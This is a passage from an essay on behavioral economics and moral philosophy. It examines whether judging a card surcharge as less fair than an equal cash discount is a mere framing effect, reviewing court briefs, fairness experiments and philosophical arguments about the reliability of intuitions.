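In a clean test of the label, separate groups would each see one of two signs, like the shop's signs for its cash and card prices. Both prices would be clear from the start, and participants would say whether the shop was treating its customers fairly. Researchers have tried several approaches, but each study falls short of this test in some way.

Much of the argument took place in *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman*, the case over New York's surcharge law. The five businesses that sued argued that customers react more strongly to a surcharge than to an equal discount, so the law only stopped merchants from describing their prices in the most effective way. Scholars of law and behavioral economics filed briefs supporting them. A federal appeals court accepted the businesses' claim about customers but upheld the law, and the Supreme Court's decision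 did not address that claim.

In *Behavioral Economics Goes to Court*, Zywicki, Manne and Stout (2017) argued that the evidence behind those claims was weak. All three were affiliated with a research center that had received money from both card networks and merchants. They pointed out that the courts had relied heavily on Thaler's early explanation of the card industry's lobbying, which he had not tested. The briefs added a survey, some figures from a retailer and an experiment.

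In the Dutch survey, 74% of consumers took a negative view of merchants charging a fee for card payments, while only 21% took a positive view of discounts for paying another way. Zywicki and colleagues replied that people may have been thinking of surcharges they had encountered, which often exceeded the merchant's extra cost. Most Dutch cardholders also paid an annual fee of about €34 and could have felt that they were paying twice. Both merchants and consumers in the survey also said that discounts worked better at changing customers' behavior.

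That last finding weakened the businesses' case, which depended on surcharges being better at moving customers from cards to cash. It matters less for fairness, because people can resent a charge and still pay it. The Dutch answers do suggest that people disapprove of surcharges far more than they welcome discounts. But the questions, as Zywicki and colleagues quoted them, mentioned no amounts, so respondents were not comparing two descriptions of the same prices.

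When IKEA added a 70-pence surcharge to credit card payments in Britain in 2004, 37% of credit card transactions moved to debit cards. In 2010, it offered American customers 3% off their next visit for using a debit card with a PIN, and only 9% took the offer. Zywicki and colleagues rightly objected that these figures can't be compared. They come from different countries and years, and a discount on a future visit is worth little to someone who may not return.

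A behavioral researcher ran the experiment for the case, comparing equivalent labels for the same prices. He recruited 800 people online and asked them to imagine buying food when they had both a credit card and $220 in cash available. One group read that the regular price was $130, with a surcharge raising it to $133.90 for card payments. The other read that the regular price was $133.90, with a discount lowering it to $130 for cash payments. In the surcharge group, 11% chose to pay by card, compared with 18% in the discount group.

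Zywicki and colleagues considered the scenario unrealistic. The typical American carried about $22 in cash at the time, and only 8% regularly carried $200 or more. In real stores, far fewer than 80% or 90% of customers switch to cash to save 3%. These are good reasons not to use the figures to predict what shoppers will do, but they don't explain why the two groups differed, since both imagined the same purse and the same prices. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that the label can affect a choice. It isn't evidence about fairness, because the researcher asked people how they would pay, and someone can avoid a surcharge just to avoid a loss.

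The most useful part of the critique for the fairness question is an example about buying a mattress. One store advertises a mattress for $1,000, and another advertises a similar one for $1,030. A shopper chooses the cheaper store, spends an hour trying out mattresses, and learns at the register that paying by card adds 6%. She has only $22 in cash, so she uses her card and pays $1,060. She has good reason to feel cheated, whatever the fee is called. A discount at the register could not have made her pay more than the advertised price.

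If people think of such experiences when they hear "surcharge", their dislike of the word has some basis in how merchants use surcharges. But that dislike would be misplaced if applied to a shop that posts both prices at the door. Neither the Dutch survey nor the IKEA figures can distinguish a reaction to the label from a reaction to an unexpected charge.

### Small charges and stated reasons

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Size Doesn't Matter*, did ask about fairness, but for condiment charges, not card payments. They had 504 people imagine running out of wasabi during a $25 meal at a Japanese restaurant. An extra bowl was either free or cost one cent, ten cents, 50 cents or a dollar. The average fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, was 6.49 when the wasabi was free, 5.85 at one cent and 4.45 at a dollar.

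A one-cent charge therefore produced almost a third of the drop that a one-dollar charge did, which is hard to explain by the amount of money. But the study tested whether there was a charge at all, not what the restaurant called it. Customers who paid for wasabi also paid more in total, even if only by a cent.

In a later experiment by Lee and colleagues, all 140 participants imagined paying $25.50 at a burger restaurant, which either charged 50 cents of that for ketchup or included the ketchup. The average fairness rating was 2.69 with the separate charge and 5.19 without it. Presentation may not explain all of this very large difference, because one of the two fairness questions asked about the price of the ketchup itself, and people will rate a price of zero as fairer than 50 cents. The underlying prices also differed, because a customer who didn't want ketchup could save 50 cents only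 at the restaurant that charged for it separately.

Lee and colleagues thought people objected because they see free condiments as a gesture of goodwill, and a charge turns the gesture into a sale. To test this, they had some participants first read about relationships in which people give without expecting anything back, and others read about fair exchange. A 50-cent wasabi charge made the first group less willing to return to the restaurant, even though the total bill was the same, but it made almost no difference to the second group. Customers are less likely to think of card processing as a gift, so the wasabi results may not carry over to card fees.

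By contrast, other research that Lee and colleagues reviewed found that when sellers split a price into a base price and a small surcharge, customers often underestimate the total and buy more. A pricing agent that learned only from sales could infer that customers like small surcharges, while one that learned from fairness ratings could infer that customers dislike them.

The same review mentions a study that comes closer to testing wording alone. Shibin Sheng and co-authors found in 2007 that people rated an identical extra charge as fairer when the seller called it "shipping and handling" rather than a "surcharge". But customers could also tell from the name "shipping and handling" what they were paying for.

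Friedman and Toubia found a similar effect in a study of 611 people. Every participant learned that a university had moved online and cut tuition by 5%, which matched its savings. The average rating was 6.46 out of 9 when the university described the cut as making up for the move online, and 7.10 when it added that it was also passing on its savings. The facts and the money were the same, but the university described its motives differently, and participants who care about motives could treat that as relevant.

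### What shoppers do at the register

Stavins and Wu (2017), in *Payment Discounts and Surcharges*, analyzed payment diaries in which 1,242 Americans recorded 6,823 real purchases in 2015. Customers reported a cash discount on 1.9% of in-person cash purchases and a surcharge on 0.9% of in-person credit card purchases. When offered a cash discount, customers who preferred another way of paying had an 11.7% probability of switching to cash because of it, after allowing for the type of store and the size of the purchase.

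The diaries can't show whether surcharges would have had more effect, because a customer who paid cash to avoid a surcharge left no record of it. The diaries also had no questions about what customers thought was fair. Surcharges may have been rare because stores feared a backlash, but American merchants also had to follow stricter rules for surcharges than for discounts.

Australian merchants were also cautious at first. They gained the right to surcharge credit cards in 2003, but Stavins and Wu reported that only 7% did so in 2006. By 2010, 40% of large merchants and 20% of small ones had started. If fear of the public's reaction had held merchants back, it faded within a few years. That fits the idea that people get used to a practice, although the later ban on surcharges suggests that not everyone did.

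The studies differ in whether they held the money constant and in what they measured.

| Study | What differed | Same money? | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment for the New York case | "Surcharge" or "discount" | Yes | Choice of payment | 11% against 18% chose the card |
| Dutch survey | Card fee or discount | No amounts given | Approval | 74% negative about fees, 21% positive about discounts |
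| One-cent wasabi charge | Charge or no charge | No | Fairness | 5.85 against 6.49 out of 7 |
| 50-cent ketchup charge | Separate or included | Same bill | Fairness | 2.69 against 5.19 out of 7 |
| Tuition cut | Stated reason | Yes | Fairness | 6.46 against 7.10 out of 9 |
| American payment diaries | Discounts and surcharges in real stores | No | Choice of payment | Discounts moved some customers to cash |

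Only the experiment for the New York case compared a surcharge with an equivalent discount, and it did not measure judgments of fairness. The tuition study measured them and held the money constant, but it varied the reason for a price cut. None of these researchers showed people the two signs for the same shop and asked whether the shop was being fair.

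## When two descriptions are the same case

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment, and people who saw both of the shop's signs still called only the surcharge unfair. They would be contradicting themselves only if the signs described the same case in every way that matters to fairness. Many pairs from the fairness surveys differ in a way that matters to fairness, so a person can answer them differently without being inconsistent.

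### A test for sameness

Under one proposed standard, two descriptions match if they are logically equivalent, meaning the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other, as with an 85% survival rate and a 15% death rate. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that responding differently to logically equivalent descriptions isn't enough to show that someone is irrational. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning a listener can't learn anything relevant from one that she couldn't learn from the other.

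Kahneman came to favor a more lenient standard. In a passage from 2000 that McKenzie and colleagues quote, he wrote that the person deciding should determine, "after due consideration of both problems", whether the differences justify different choices. Researchers then don't have to decide whether the two problems are equivalent. But this standard may be too lenient for fairness, because a landlord who condemns other people's rent increases and excuses his own could meet it by sincerely insisting that his case is different.

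*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) sets out a formal model in which whether two descriptions are equivalent depends on what a person believes. The model treats "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" as separate statements, which are equivalent for a person only if she believes that k patients live exactly when 100 − k die. Similarly, a customer can recognize the shop's two signs as equivalent only if she knows both prices and knows that they apply to everybody.

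A test for fairness cases can combine these ideas:

1. List the facts under each description: who pays or receives what, what they had before, what anyone led them to expect, and when they found out. If the lists differ, the cases differ.
2. If the lists match, ask whether a listener could reasonably infer something more from the wording, such as what other shops charge. If so, add the missing information to both descriptions and collect the judgments again.
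3. If the judgments still differ, the wording alone is responsible, and the charge of inconsistency holds.

A difference in the facts gives someone a possible reason for judging two cases differently, but not necessarily a good one. The list of facts has to leave out people's reactions to the wording. If annoyance at the word "surcharge" counted as a difference, any two descriptions that provoked different reactions would describe different cases, and judging them differently could never be inconsistent.

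### Sorting the fairness cases

| Pair | What stays the same | What differs | Same case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card surcharge or cash discount | Every customer's price | The label | Yes, if customers know both prices from the start |
| Tax exemption for parents or extra tax on the childless | Every family's tax | The starting point of the tax table | Yes |
| Car above list price or discount withdrawn | The $200 increase | The final price | No |
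| Pay cut without inflation or small raise with high inflation | Roughly what the wage buys | The burden of debts and the value of savings | Nearly |
| Wage cut or cancelled bonus | Roughly the money lost | What workers could count on | No |
| Lower wage for the current worker or for a replacement | The shop's saving | Who receives the lower wage | No |

The two descriptions in the card example are the same case only if customers learn both prices at the same time. The mattress buyer didn't hear about the card fee until he or she was at the register.

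In the car pair, both dealers raise the price by $200, but from different starting prices. Suppose the list price is $10,000. One dealer goes from $10,000 to $10,200 and the other from $9,800 to $10,000, so the first dealer's customers pay $200 more than the second's. To isolate the effect of the label, a researcher would have both dealers go from $9,800 to $10,000 and vary only which of the two figures was the list price. Even then, buyers might take the list price as a sign of what other dealers charge, so the researcher would also have to tell them what other dealers charge.

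The inflation pair comes closer to being one case, but the two outcomes differ for workers with debts. Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a month and pays $800 of it on a fixed-rate mortgage. After a 7% cut with stable prices, she has $1,060 left for everything else. After a 5% raise with 12% inflation, she has $1,300 left, which buys what about $1,161 used to buy. She is better off with the inflation because her mortgage payment doesn't rise, but inflation would reduce the value of any cash savings a worker had. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out on the telephone, so money illusion is still a plausible explanation for much of the gap in their answers.

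Employers tend to present a wage as settled and a bonus as dependent on results, so people usually have different expectations of each. Someone who judges a wage cut more harshly than the loss of a bonus may do so because they think people should keep their commitments. That reason is weaker if a company has paid the same bonus every year and told its staff to count on it.

The lower wage goes to different people in the two photocopying-shop cases, so they are not a framing effect. An economist who thinks this difference shouldn't matter disagrees with the public about what employers owe their workers, and neither side has to be inconsistent.

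### What people say after comparing both versions

Psychologists have often used "framing effect" loosely, to cover pairs of questions that differ only in ways that are irrelevant under standard decision theory. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, asked whether people who answer such questions agree that the differences are irrelevant. When people treat two versions differently, the framing effect is true if they say, after comparing the versions, that both should be treated alike, and pseudo if they say the versions should be treated differently.

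She gave 31 undergraduates nine pairs of problems on a computer, never showing the two versions of a pair one after the other. Then she showed them the two versions of each pair side by side and asked whether "the two situations should be treated the same way or differently".

| Pair | Answered the versions differently | Said they should be treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Price for a beer from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery | 55% | 60% |
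| Restaurant wine at $5 over the store price, or a $5 fee to bring your own | 58% | 36% |
| Late appetizer because the waiter forgot or the kitchen was busy | 80% | 36% |
| Trip to save $5 on a $125 jacket or a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |
| Price to sell your own old wine or to buy the same kind | 77% | 80% |
| Gas with a card surcharge or a cash discount | 23% | 0% |
| Disease program in lives saved or lives lost | 65% | 10% |
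| Painful tennis after paying for a club or not | 77% | 73% |
| Finishing a too-rich dessert that was paid for or free | 39% | 23% |

(For the beer and tennis problems, Frisch's text also gives figures that differ from her table. The table's figures, used here, match her averages.)

The disease problem showed the clearest true effect, because at least 55% of the students must have answered its two versions differently without believing that they should. The wine-selling and tennis problems produced pseudo effects, because most students answered the two versions differently and most thought this was right. Frisch found no significant difference between types of problem, so an AI agent can't assume that every effect involving gains and losses is a mistake.

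The gas station problem is nearly the same as the card example. Gas cost 90 cents a gallon with 5 cents added for cards, or 95 cents with 5 cents off for cash. On a scale from 1 (definitely cash) to 10 (definitely card), the average answers were 3.0 and 3.2, too close to count as an effect. None of the 31 students thought the versions should be treated differently, though with so few students, as many as one in ten similar students could still disagree. This is good evidence that people recognize the two labels as equivalent when they compare them. But Frisch asked how the students would pay, and didn't ask what was fair in any of the nine pairs. Someone could think the label shouldn't affect how she pays and still think worse of a shop that uses the word "surcharge".

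Whether an effect is true or pseudo can also vary from person to person. McKenzie and colleagues report results for the disease problem from two further experiments that Frisch published in 1993. Among participants who answered its versions differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other said afterward that the versions should be treated the same. So roughly a third to a half of those who showed the best-known framing effect didn't think they had made a mistake. Some may have had a reason when they answered, while others may have been defending the answers they had given.

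### Whether more thought removes the effect

If framing effects came from carelessness, people who thought harder should show smaller ones. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested this in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven problems, showing each student only one version of a problem. Half of the students had to give reasons for their answers, and all 365 filled in a questionnaire measuring how much they enjoyed effortful thinking.

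All seven problems produced framing effects. Of 28 tests of whether giving reasons or enjoying thinking changed a framing effect, only one was statistically significant, and there the students who gave reasons were more affected by the wording.

Two of the problems were about fairness. One repeated the 1986 inflation pair, and on a four-point scale where higher meant fairer, students rated the pay cut 2.35 and the small raise 2.79. Direct repeats of the original loss questions are rare, and in this one the difference appeared again, at least among students at one university.

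The other was a version of Schelling's tax exercise. Students said whether the allowance per child should be larger for the poor (scored 1), the same for both (0) or larger for the rich (−1). The average was 0.45 when the problem described a benefit for having more children and −0.90 when it described a surcharge for having fewer. Because the two versions describe the same tax difference, this is much stronger evidence that wording alone can reverse a judgment of fairness than any of the surcharge studies provides.

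In a second study, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and both versions of a problem about an election. On the disease problem, 79% of those who most enjoyed thinking gave the same answer twice, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording had affected both groups' first answers equally. Those who most enjoyed thinking had noticed the repetition and matched their second answer to their first.

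A consistent answer can therefore still depend on which wording came first. If fairness judgments work the same way, a rater who sees the surcharge sign first might condemn both signs, and one who sees the discount sign first might accept both. Developers who show raters both versions would need to vary the order and check whether it changes the verdict.

### What listeners learn from the choice of words

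People don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from which of two equivalent descriptions a speaker picks. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. In one of their experiments, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Calling a cup "half empty" suggests that it used to hold more, and participants asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had been full.

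A later experiment showed that such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. One group read that a basketball player either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and those who read "made" valued him more highly. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs, and those who read "made" guessed that typical players make fewer shots. Everyone in a third group read the same neutral description, which gave both the 40% and the 60%, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more highly when the estimate came from a person who had read "made". People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect.

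Customers could draw similar conclusions from the shop's signs. A surcharge suggests the shop is singling out people who pay by card, while a discount suggests it is doing cash customers a favor. They might also infer what other shops charge, or whether the owner wants to discourage cards.

These inferences justify different judgments only if they tend to be true. McKenzie and colleagues say that an explanation of this kind must show that the conditions under which speakers choose a wording also justify the listener's response. For surcharges, this would mean showing that shops using the word are more likely to hide fees or charge more than cards cost them. The mattress example shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. In Australia, where shops can no longer surcharge the main card networks, a cash discount reveals little about the owner's attitude because the owner couldn't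 have chosen a surcharge.

An AI agent that picks the label with the best ratings would also make the wording unreliable as evidence of the facts. Customers would still take "discount" to mean that the higher price was normal, even though the agent had chosen the word only because customers liked it.

McKenzie and colleagues also asked people whether responding to wording is a mistake. Participants rated how fatty ground beef was when the label said "85% lean" and when it said "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. After seeing the labels together, only 15% of all participants changed a rating. On an 11-point scale of how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, those who had done so averaged 6.4, just above the midpoint of 6, while the others averaged 3.3. Reading arguments for and against description invariance led only 2% to change their ratings. McKenzie and colleagues caution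 that the wording of the arguments could have affected the results, and they cite a study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that took another approach and got rather different results. Still, many people evidently don't think they need to correct their sensitivity to wording.

### Misjudged markups

In a model by Eyster and colleagues, customers hold a reasonable standard but get the facts wrong. They dislike a high markup, meaning a price far above what it costs the firm to supply one more unit. They can't see that cost, so they estimate it from the price. When the price goes up, they raise their estimate too little because they stay too close to what they believed before.

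In a simplified version, a customer gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to her old belief:

estimated cost = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × (new price ÷ usual markup).

Suppose an item costs the shop $80 and sells for $100, a markup of 25%. The cost then rises to $88 and the shop charges $110, so the markup is still 25%. A customer with w = 0.5 estimates the new cost at $84, halfway between $80 and $88. She therefore thinks the markup has risen to about 31% and objects to the price, although the markup hasn't changed.

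Some survey evidence supports this. In a study that Eyster and colleagues cite, 362 people in New Jersey imagined that all pay, benefits and prices had risen by about 25%, and that an armchair they had planned to buy had gone from $400 to $500. They could afford it exactly as well as before, but 38% said they would be less likely to buy it. In a much smaller telephone survey of 40 Americans, 58% said a new 25-cent charge for using a cash machine was fair when higher costs justified it, compared with 29% when costs did not justify it.

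If the model is right, the customer has misjudged the firm's costs, but her dislike of high markups may be sound. The remedy is to tell her the actual costs. An agent that dismissed her complaint as a framing effect would also dismiss her real standard about markups, but taking the complaint at face value would penalize a firm that had only covered its costs.

The model is about price levels, so it doesn't by itself explain why a surcharge would seem less fair than an equal discount. It could if customers who see a $100 price assume that it already covers the shop's costs, so that a further $3 looks like pure profit. Then telling customers who see either sign that each card payment costs the shop $3 should make their judgments converge. If the judgments still differed, the cause would have to be something other than a misjudged markup.

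### Can it be rational to judge one outcome in two ways?

In *Against extensionality* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that a framing effect can be rational even when the person knows that both descriptions fit the same outcome. His argument relies on what he calls quasi-cyclical preferences. Let o be an outcome, F₁(o) and F₂(o) two ways of framing it, and A some alternative. A person has quasi-cyclical preferences if she prefers F₁(o) to A and A to F₂(o), while knowing that F₁ and F₂ frame the same outcome.

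His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, which he prefers to Murdering his Daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez argues that people always choose between outcomes seen in a particular way. Each way of seeing a complex decision brings out different reasons, and a rational person should be sensitive to all of them. He concludes that quasi-cyclical preferences are rational if they result from taking every reason seriously. He sees the same structure in disputes about fairness. When Britain introduced a flat local tax in the 1980s, the name "community charge" emphasized that everyone would pay the same for the same services, while "poll tax" drew attention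 to how inequitable it was.

A shopper could have preferences like Agamemnon's about a much smaller matter. Suppose she can pay $103 by card here or walk to another shop and pay $102. She would stay if paying by card meant missing a $3 discount but would walk if it meant paying a $3 surcharge, even though she knows that she would pay $103 here either way. Bermúdez's argument gives her little support, because he defends such preferences only in decisions too complex to settle by a single value. According to Ivanković's (2022) review of his book *Frame It Again*, Bermúdez thinks people are irrational if they learn that "25 percent lean" beef is 75% fat and still don't adjust their preferences. The shopper's case is more like the beef example than Agamemnon's dilemma.

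The tax example fits Bermúdez's argument better, because someone can want both to help poor parents and to have rich childless people pay more. But the government has to adopt one tax table, and preferences that reverse when the description changes don't determine which one.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of an outcome. On their view, Agamemnon faces an ordinary trade-off. He wants to obey the goddess and dreads killing his daughter, and he has to weigh both against the loss of his fleet. Ivanković similarly suggests that Agamemnon's "preferences" may only be considerations he hasn't yet weighed, since someone who really acted on quasi-cyclical preferences might accept a series of trades that left him poorer each time around. The shopper, likewise, can consider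 the extra dollar, the walk and whether the shop is penalizing her, and reach one verdict about paying $103 there. Weisel and Zultan accept, however, that framing can change how people perceive an aspect of an outcome, so changing the sign could still change her verdict.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree with much of Bermúdez's conclusion but give a different reason for it. Description invariance assumes that a rational person can rank any two options or consider them exactly equal. Real values are often less precise. Someone may think a mug is worth between $5 and $10 without having an exact figure, or may accept two values and have no rule for when they conflict. If neither of two options is better by her own standards, she can choose one under one description and the other under another without making a mistake.

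Standards of fairness can be just as imprecise. A person might be sure that a card fee under $1 is fair and one over $5 is unfair, but have no settled view about amounts in between. She could then object to a $3 surcharge and accept a $3 discount without violating any standard she holds. But she would violate her standards if she accepted a $10 difference as a discount or objected to a ten-cent one as a surcharge. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the amount. If it is right, the label should matter most for middling fees and hardly at all for very small or very large ones.

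## The argument for correcting judgments that change with wording

When two descriptions pass the test for being the same case and someone still judges them differently, only the wording can explain the difference. The argument for correcting such judgments has four premises:

1. Some fairness judgments change when only the wording changes.
2. Wording alone has no bearing on whether something is fair.
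3. If something with no bearing on fairness can change a judgment, the process behind the judgment is unreliable.
4. An agent should not act on unreliable judgments.

If all four hold, an agent shouldn't treat a surcharge as unfair merely because most people say it is. The argument adapts one that the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published in 2008 against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, lays out his reasoning in steps: framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, they occur in many circumstances, and people ought to know this, so in those circumstances an intuition needs support from some further argument. This conclusion is weaker than the fourth premise, because an intuition that needs support may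 still be right.

### Does wording alone change the verdict?

Schelling's tax exercise supports the first premise most clearly, because both of its descriptions fit the same tax table. Suppose a government taxes four families as follows.

| Income | Tax with no children | Tax with two children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Rich | $30,000 | $28,000 | $2,000 |

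Schelling's students rejected a tax table when it was described as giving rich parents a larger tax break than poor parents, but endorsed the same table when it was described as charging rich childless people a larger penalty than poor ones. The same reversal appeared in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment.

The largest body of evidence concerns a different kind of wording, which describes options by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones, such as lives lost. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments on this wording with 49,564 participants. In the experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the groups' answers differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If half of the people who read one wording approved of an option, an effect of that size would mean that roughly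 69% of those who read the other wording approved.

This average is probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, and McDonald and colleagues found suspiciously few small studies with weak results. When they added 93 hypothetical studies to make up for the missing ones, the average fell to d = 0.22, enough to move approval from 50% to about 59%. The within-subjects experiments, which came from only 19 articles, gave d = 0.67. That figure isn't comparable with the other two, because researchers calculate it from how much the change in answers varies between people, not how much the answers themselves vary.

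Few of these results are about money. McDonald and colleagues counted unfair prices as a moral issue, but 214 of the effects they compared came from cases where lives were at risk, and only 25 from other cases. The average effect was 0.51 in the first group and 0.43 in the second, before any correction for missing studies, and chance could explain the difference. Nearly half of all the effects came from the original disease problem. The first premise is therefore secure for choices between saving lives and preventing deaths, and well supported for taxes. It is still a guess for card surcharges, since nobody seems to have run the clean experiment.

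Framing affects experts as well as the public. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky option when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about people saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%, so the philosophers' gap was, if anything, slightly larger.

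Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about other ways of describing the case. The instructions roughly doubled the time people took on some problems but did not reduce the framing effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better than the rest, although there were too few of them to rule out a modest improvement. Developers therefore can't count on avoiding framing effects by hiring better-educated raters or asking raters to think harder.

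Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledged that the experts may have been responding to something relevant. For instance, "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option more attractive. They doubted this explanation because people's answers to a second problem moved toward their answers to the first, even though the phrases still meant the same thing. But if some explanation of this kind is right, the problem lies with the second premise, not the experts.

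### Is the difference only one of wording?

The dispute over the second premise is about whether words like "surcharge" and "discount" mark a morally important distinction, since hardly anyone thinks wording alone can make a price unfair. The most important candidate is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think it is worse to drown someone than to jog past a person who is drowning. Similarly, a surcharge can look like something a shop does to its customers, while withholding a discount looks like only a failure to help them.

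In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, the philosopher Tamara Horowitz (1998) tried to explain away the distinction between doing and allowing harm. She argued that prospect theory accounts for the intuitions in a thought experiment that philosophers had used to defend the distinction. As Colombo (2018) summarizes her claim in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, what people call doing harm is a loss from one reference point, and what they call allowing harm is a forgone gain from another. If Horowitz is right, redescribing a case can turn one into the other, and a principle that many philosophers take seriously changes with wording, just as the dislike of surcharges does.

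The philosopher Frances Kamm disagreed, first in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998) and later in a book. The first of two parts of her reply, as Colombo reconstructs it, is that losses and gains describe how people end up, whereas doing and allowing describe how that outcome came about. Imposing a loss on someone is morally different from failing to prevent the same loss.

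The 1986 surveys about rent fit this part of Kamm's reply. Respondents objected less to a landlord who sold to someone planning to raise the rent than to one who raised it directly, though the tenant lost money either way. But the reply doesn't justify objecting only to the surcharge sign. The shop sets both the cash price and the card price, so it imposes the $3 difference whether the sign calls it a surcharge or a discount.

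Kamm also replies that careful thought will show which description is right. In the disease problem, the disease kills people, so every program only allows deaths, however it is worded. Colombo objects that Kamm can say this only because she already defines doing harm as intruding on another person's body or possessions. Philosophers were supposed to build such a definition from their intuitions about cases, and those intuitions are what is in dispute.

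The same difficulty affects prices. To say that a surcharge takes $3 from a customer, an agent needs to know what the customer was entitled to pay. Under dual entitlement, that is the reference price, but for a new customer the sign can set the reference price, at $100 in one case and $103 in the other. The theory therefore can't show that the surcharge is worse without relying on the wording under dispute. The theory works better for an employee whose wage has been $20 for a year, because a new description can't change what she has been earning.

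Colombo's own view is that wording affects whether people see harm as done or allowed, but mainly in borderline cases, where they use it as a hint about which familiar case this one resembles. Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, objected more generally that Horowitz's argument leaves out the role of reflection on first reactions. A psychological explanation of why someone finds a pay cut unfair doesn't settle whether she should keep that view after thinking about it. In Frisch's study, people who thought about the two gas station signs all said that they should treat them alike, but most still treated some other pairs differently. So the second premise holds for the signs but not for every pair in which one side looks like a loss.

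### How unreliable is too unreliable?

The third premise doesn't account for degrees of unreliability. A bathroom scale that is sometimes off by an ounce is still good enough for most purposes. So Demaree-Cotton revised Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that framing effects make intuitions unreliable. In her version, they do so if the frame is likely enough to determine the intuition. Sinnott-Armstrong gave no exact limit, but he suggested that a belief isn't justified if a person should put the chance of error as high as 45%.

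Demaree-Cotton then looked at how much framing had changed people's answers in published studies. In a study by Haidt and Baron, a man sells a car and lies about a defect. Among participants who first considered the lie told to a stranger, 88% thought it worse to tell the same lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who considered the friend first. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point gap to mean that 22% of people would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order. Across the studies in which the frame had a significant effect, she estimated that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She thought this was probably good enough for a belief that a person remains willing to revise.

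However, the gap between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose judgment depends on the wording. Suppose 71% of people who read one description of a price call it unfair, and 42% of people who read the other description do. (These are the figures for the two car dealers in 1986, used here as though only the wording had differed.) If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 29% of people would answer differently under the other wording. The share is higher if some people call the price unfair only under the second description, as in the second column of this table.

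| Would call the price unfair | If nobody moves against the trend | If as many as possible do |
|---|---|---|
| Under both wordings | 42% | 13% |
| Only under the first | 29% | 58% |
| Only under the second | 0% | 29% |
| Under neither | 29% | 0% |
| Answer changes with the wording | 29% | 87% |

In both columns, 71% object to the first wording and 42% to the second, so the share of people who would give the same answer either way could be anything from 13% to 71%. McDonald and colleagues criticized Demaree-Cotton on similar grounds. They argued that a gap between groups isn't the chance that the frame determined a particular person's judgment, and that the gap doesn't show how people differ.

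Within-subjects experiments can narrow the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) used one to study four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. The limit to some judgments matters because the fourth premise would let an agent set aside only those that fail. People may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to wording. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether moral judgments stay the same over time. A careful experiment would need a group that answers the same version twice, so that the researchers could subtract the changes that wording didn't cause.

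In one respect, Demaree-Cotton's estimate understates how reliable people's judgments are. A yes-or-no verdict that flips with the wording is wrong under only one of the two wordings. If 20% of verdicts flip and both wordings are equally common, wording makes about 10% of verdicts wrong. But people can also be wrong under both wordings, and no framing experiment would detect that.

Her defense is less useful to an AI agent. She averaged over everyone in a study on the grounds that people outside the laboratory seldom know which frame they have seen, but developers usually know which wording a rater saw. If nobody in the example accepts the first wording but objects to the second, 29 of the 71 people who object to the first wording, or 41%, would accept the second. Of the 58 who accept the second wording, 29 would object to the first. That is 50%, which is above the limit Sinnott-Armstrong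 suggested. Acceptance of the second, milder wording is therefore worse evidence than the average suggests.

An agent that follows the majority can also reverse its verdict when the wording changes, even if most people would not change theirs. In the same column, 71% of individuals would give the same answer under both wordings, yet the majority finds the price unfair under one and acceptable under the other.

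Several influences can also act at once. Demaree-Cotton considered this objection and found no research on how the influences combine. If three independent features of a web page each had a 20% chance of determining a shopper's verdict, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

In *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), Andow accepts for the sake of argument that people's verdicts are fairly stable, but replies that framing can still change how strongly they hold them. Someone might call a surcharge very unfair and the loss of a discount somewhat unfair. A survey that counts both answers as "unfair" would record no change, but an agent weighing the unfairness of a fee against, say, the cost of keeping a small shop open would get a different result from each answer.

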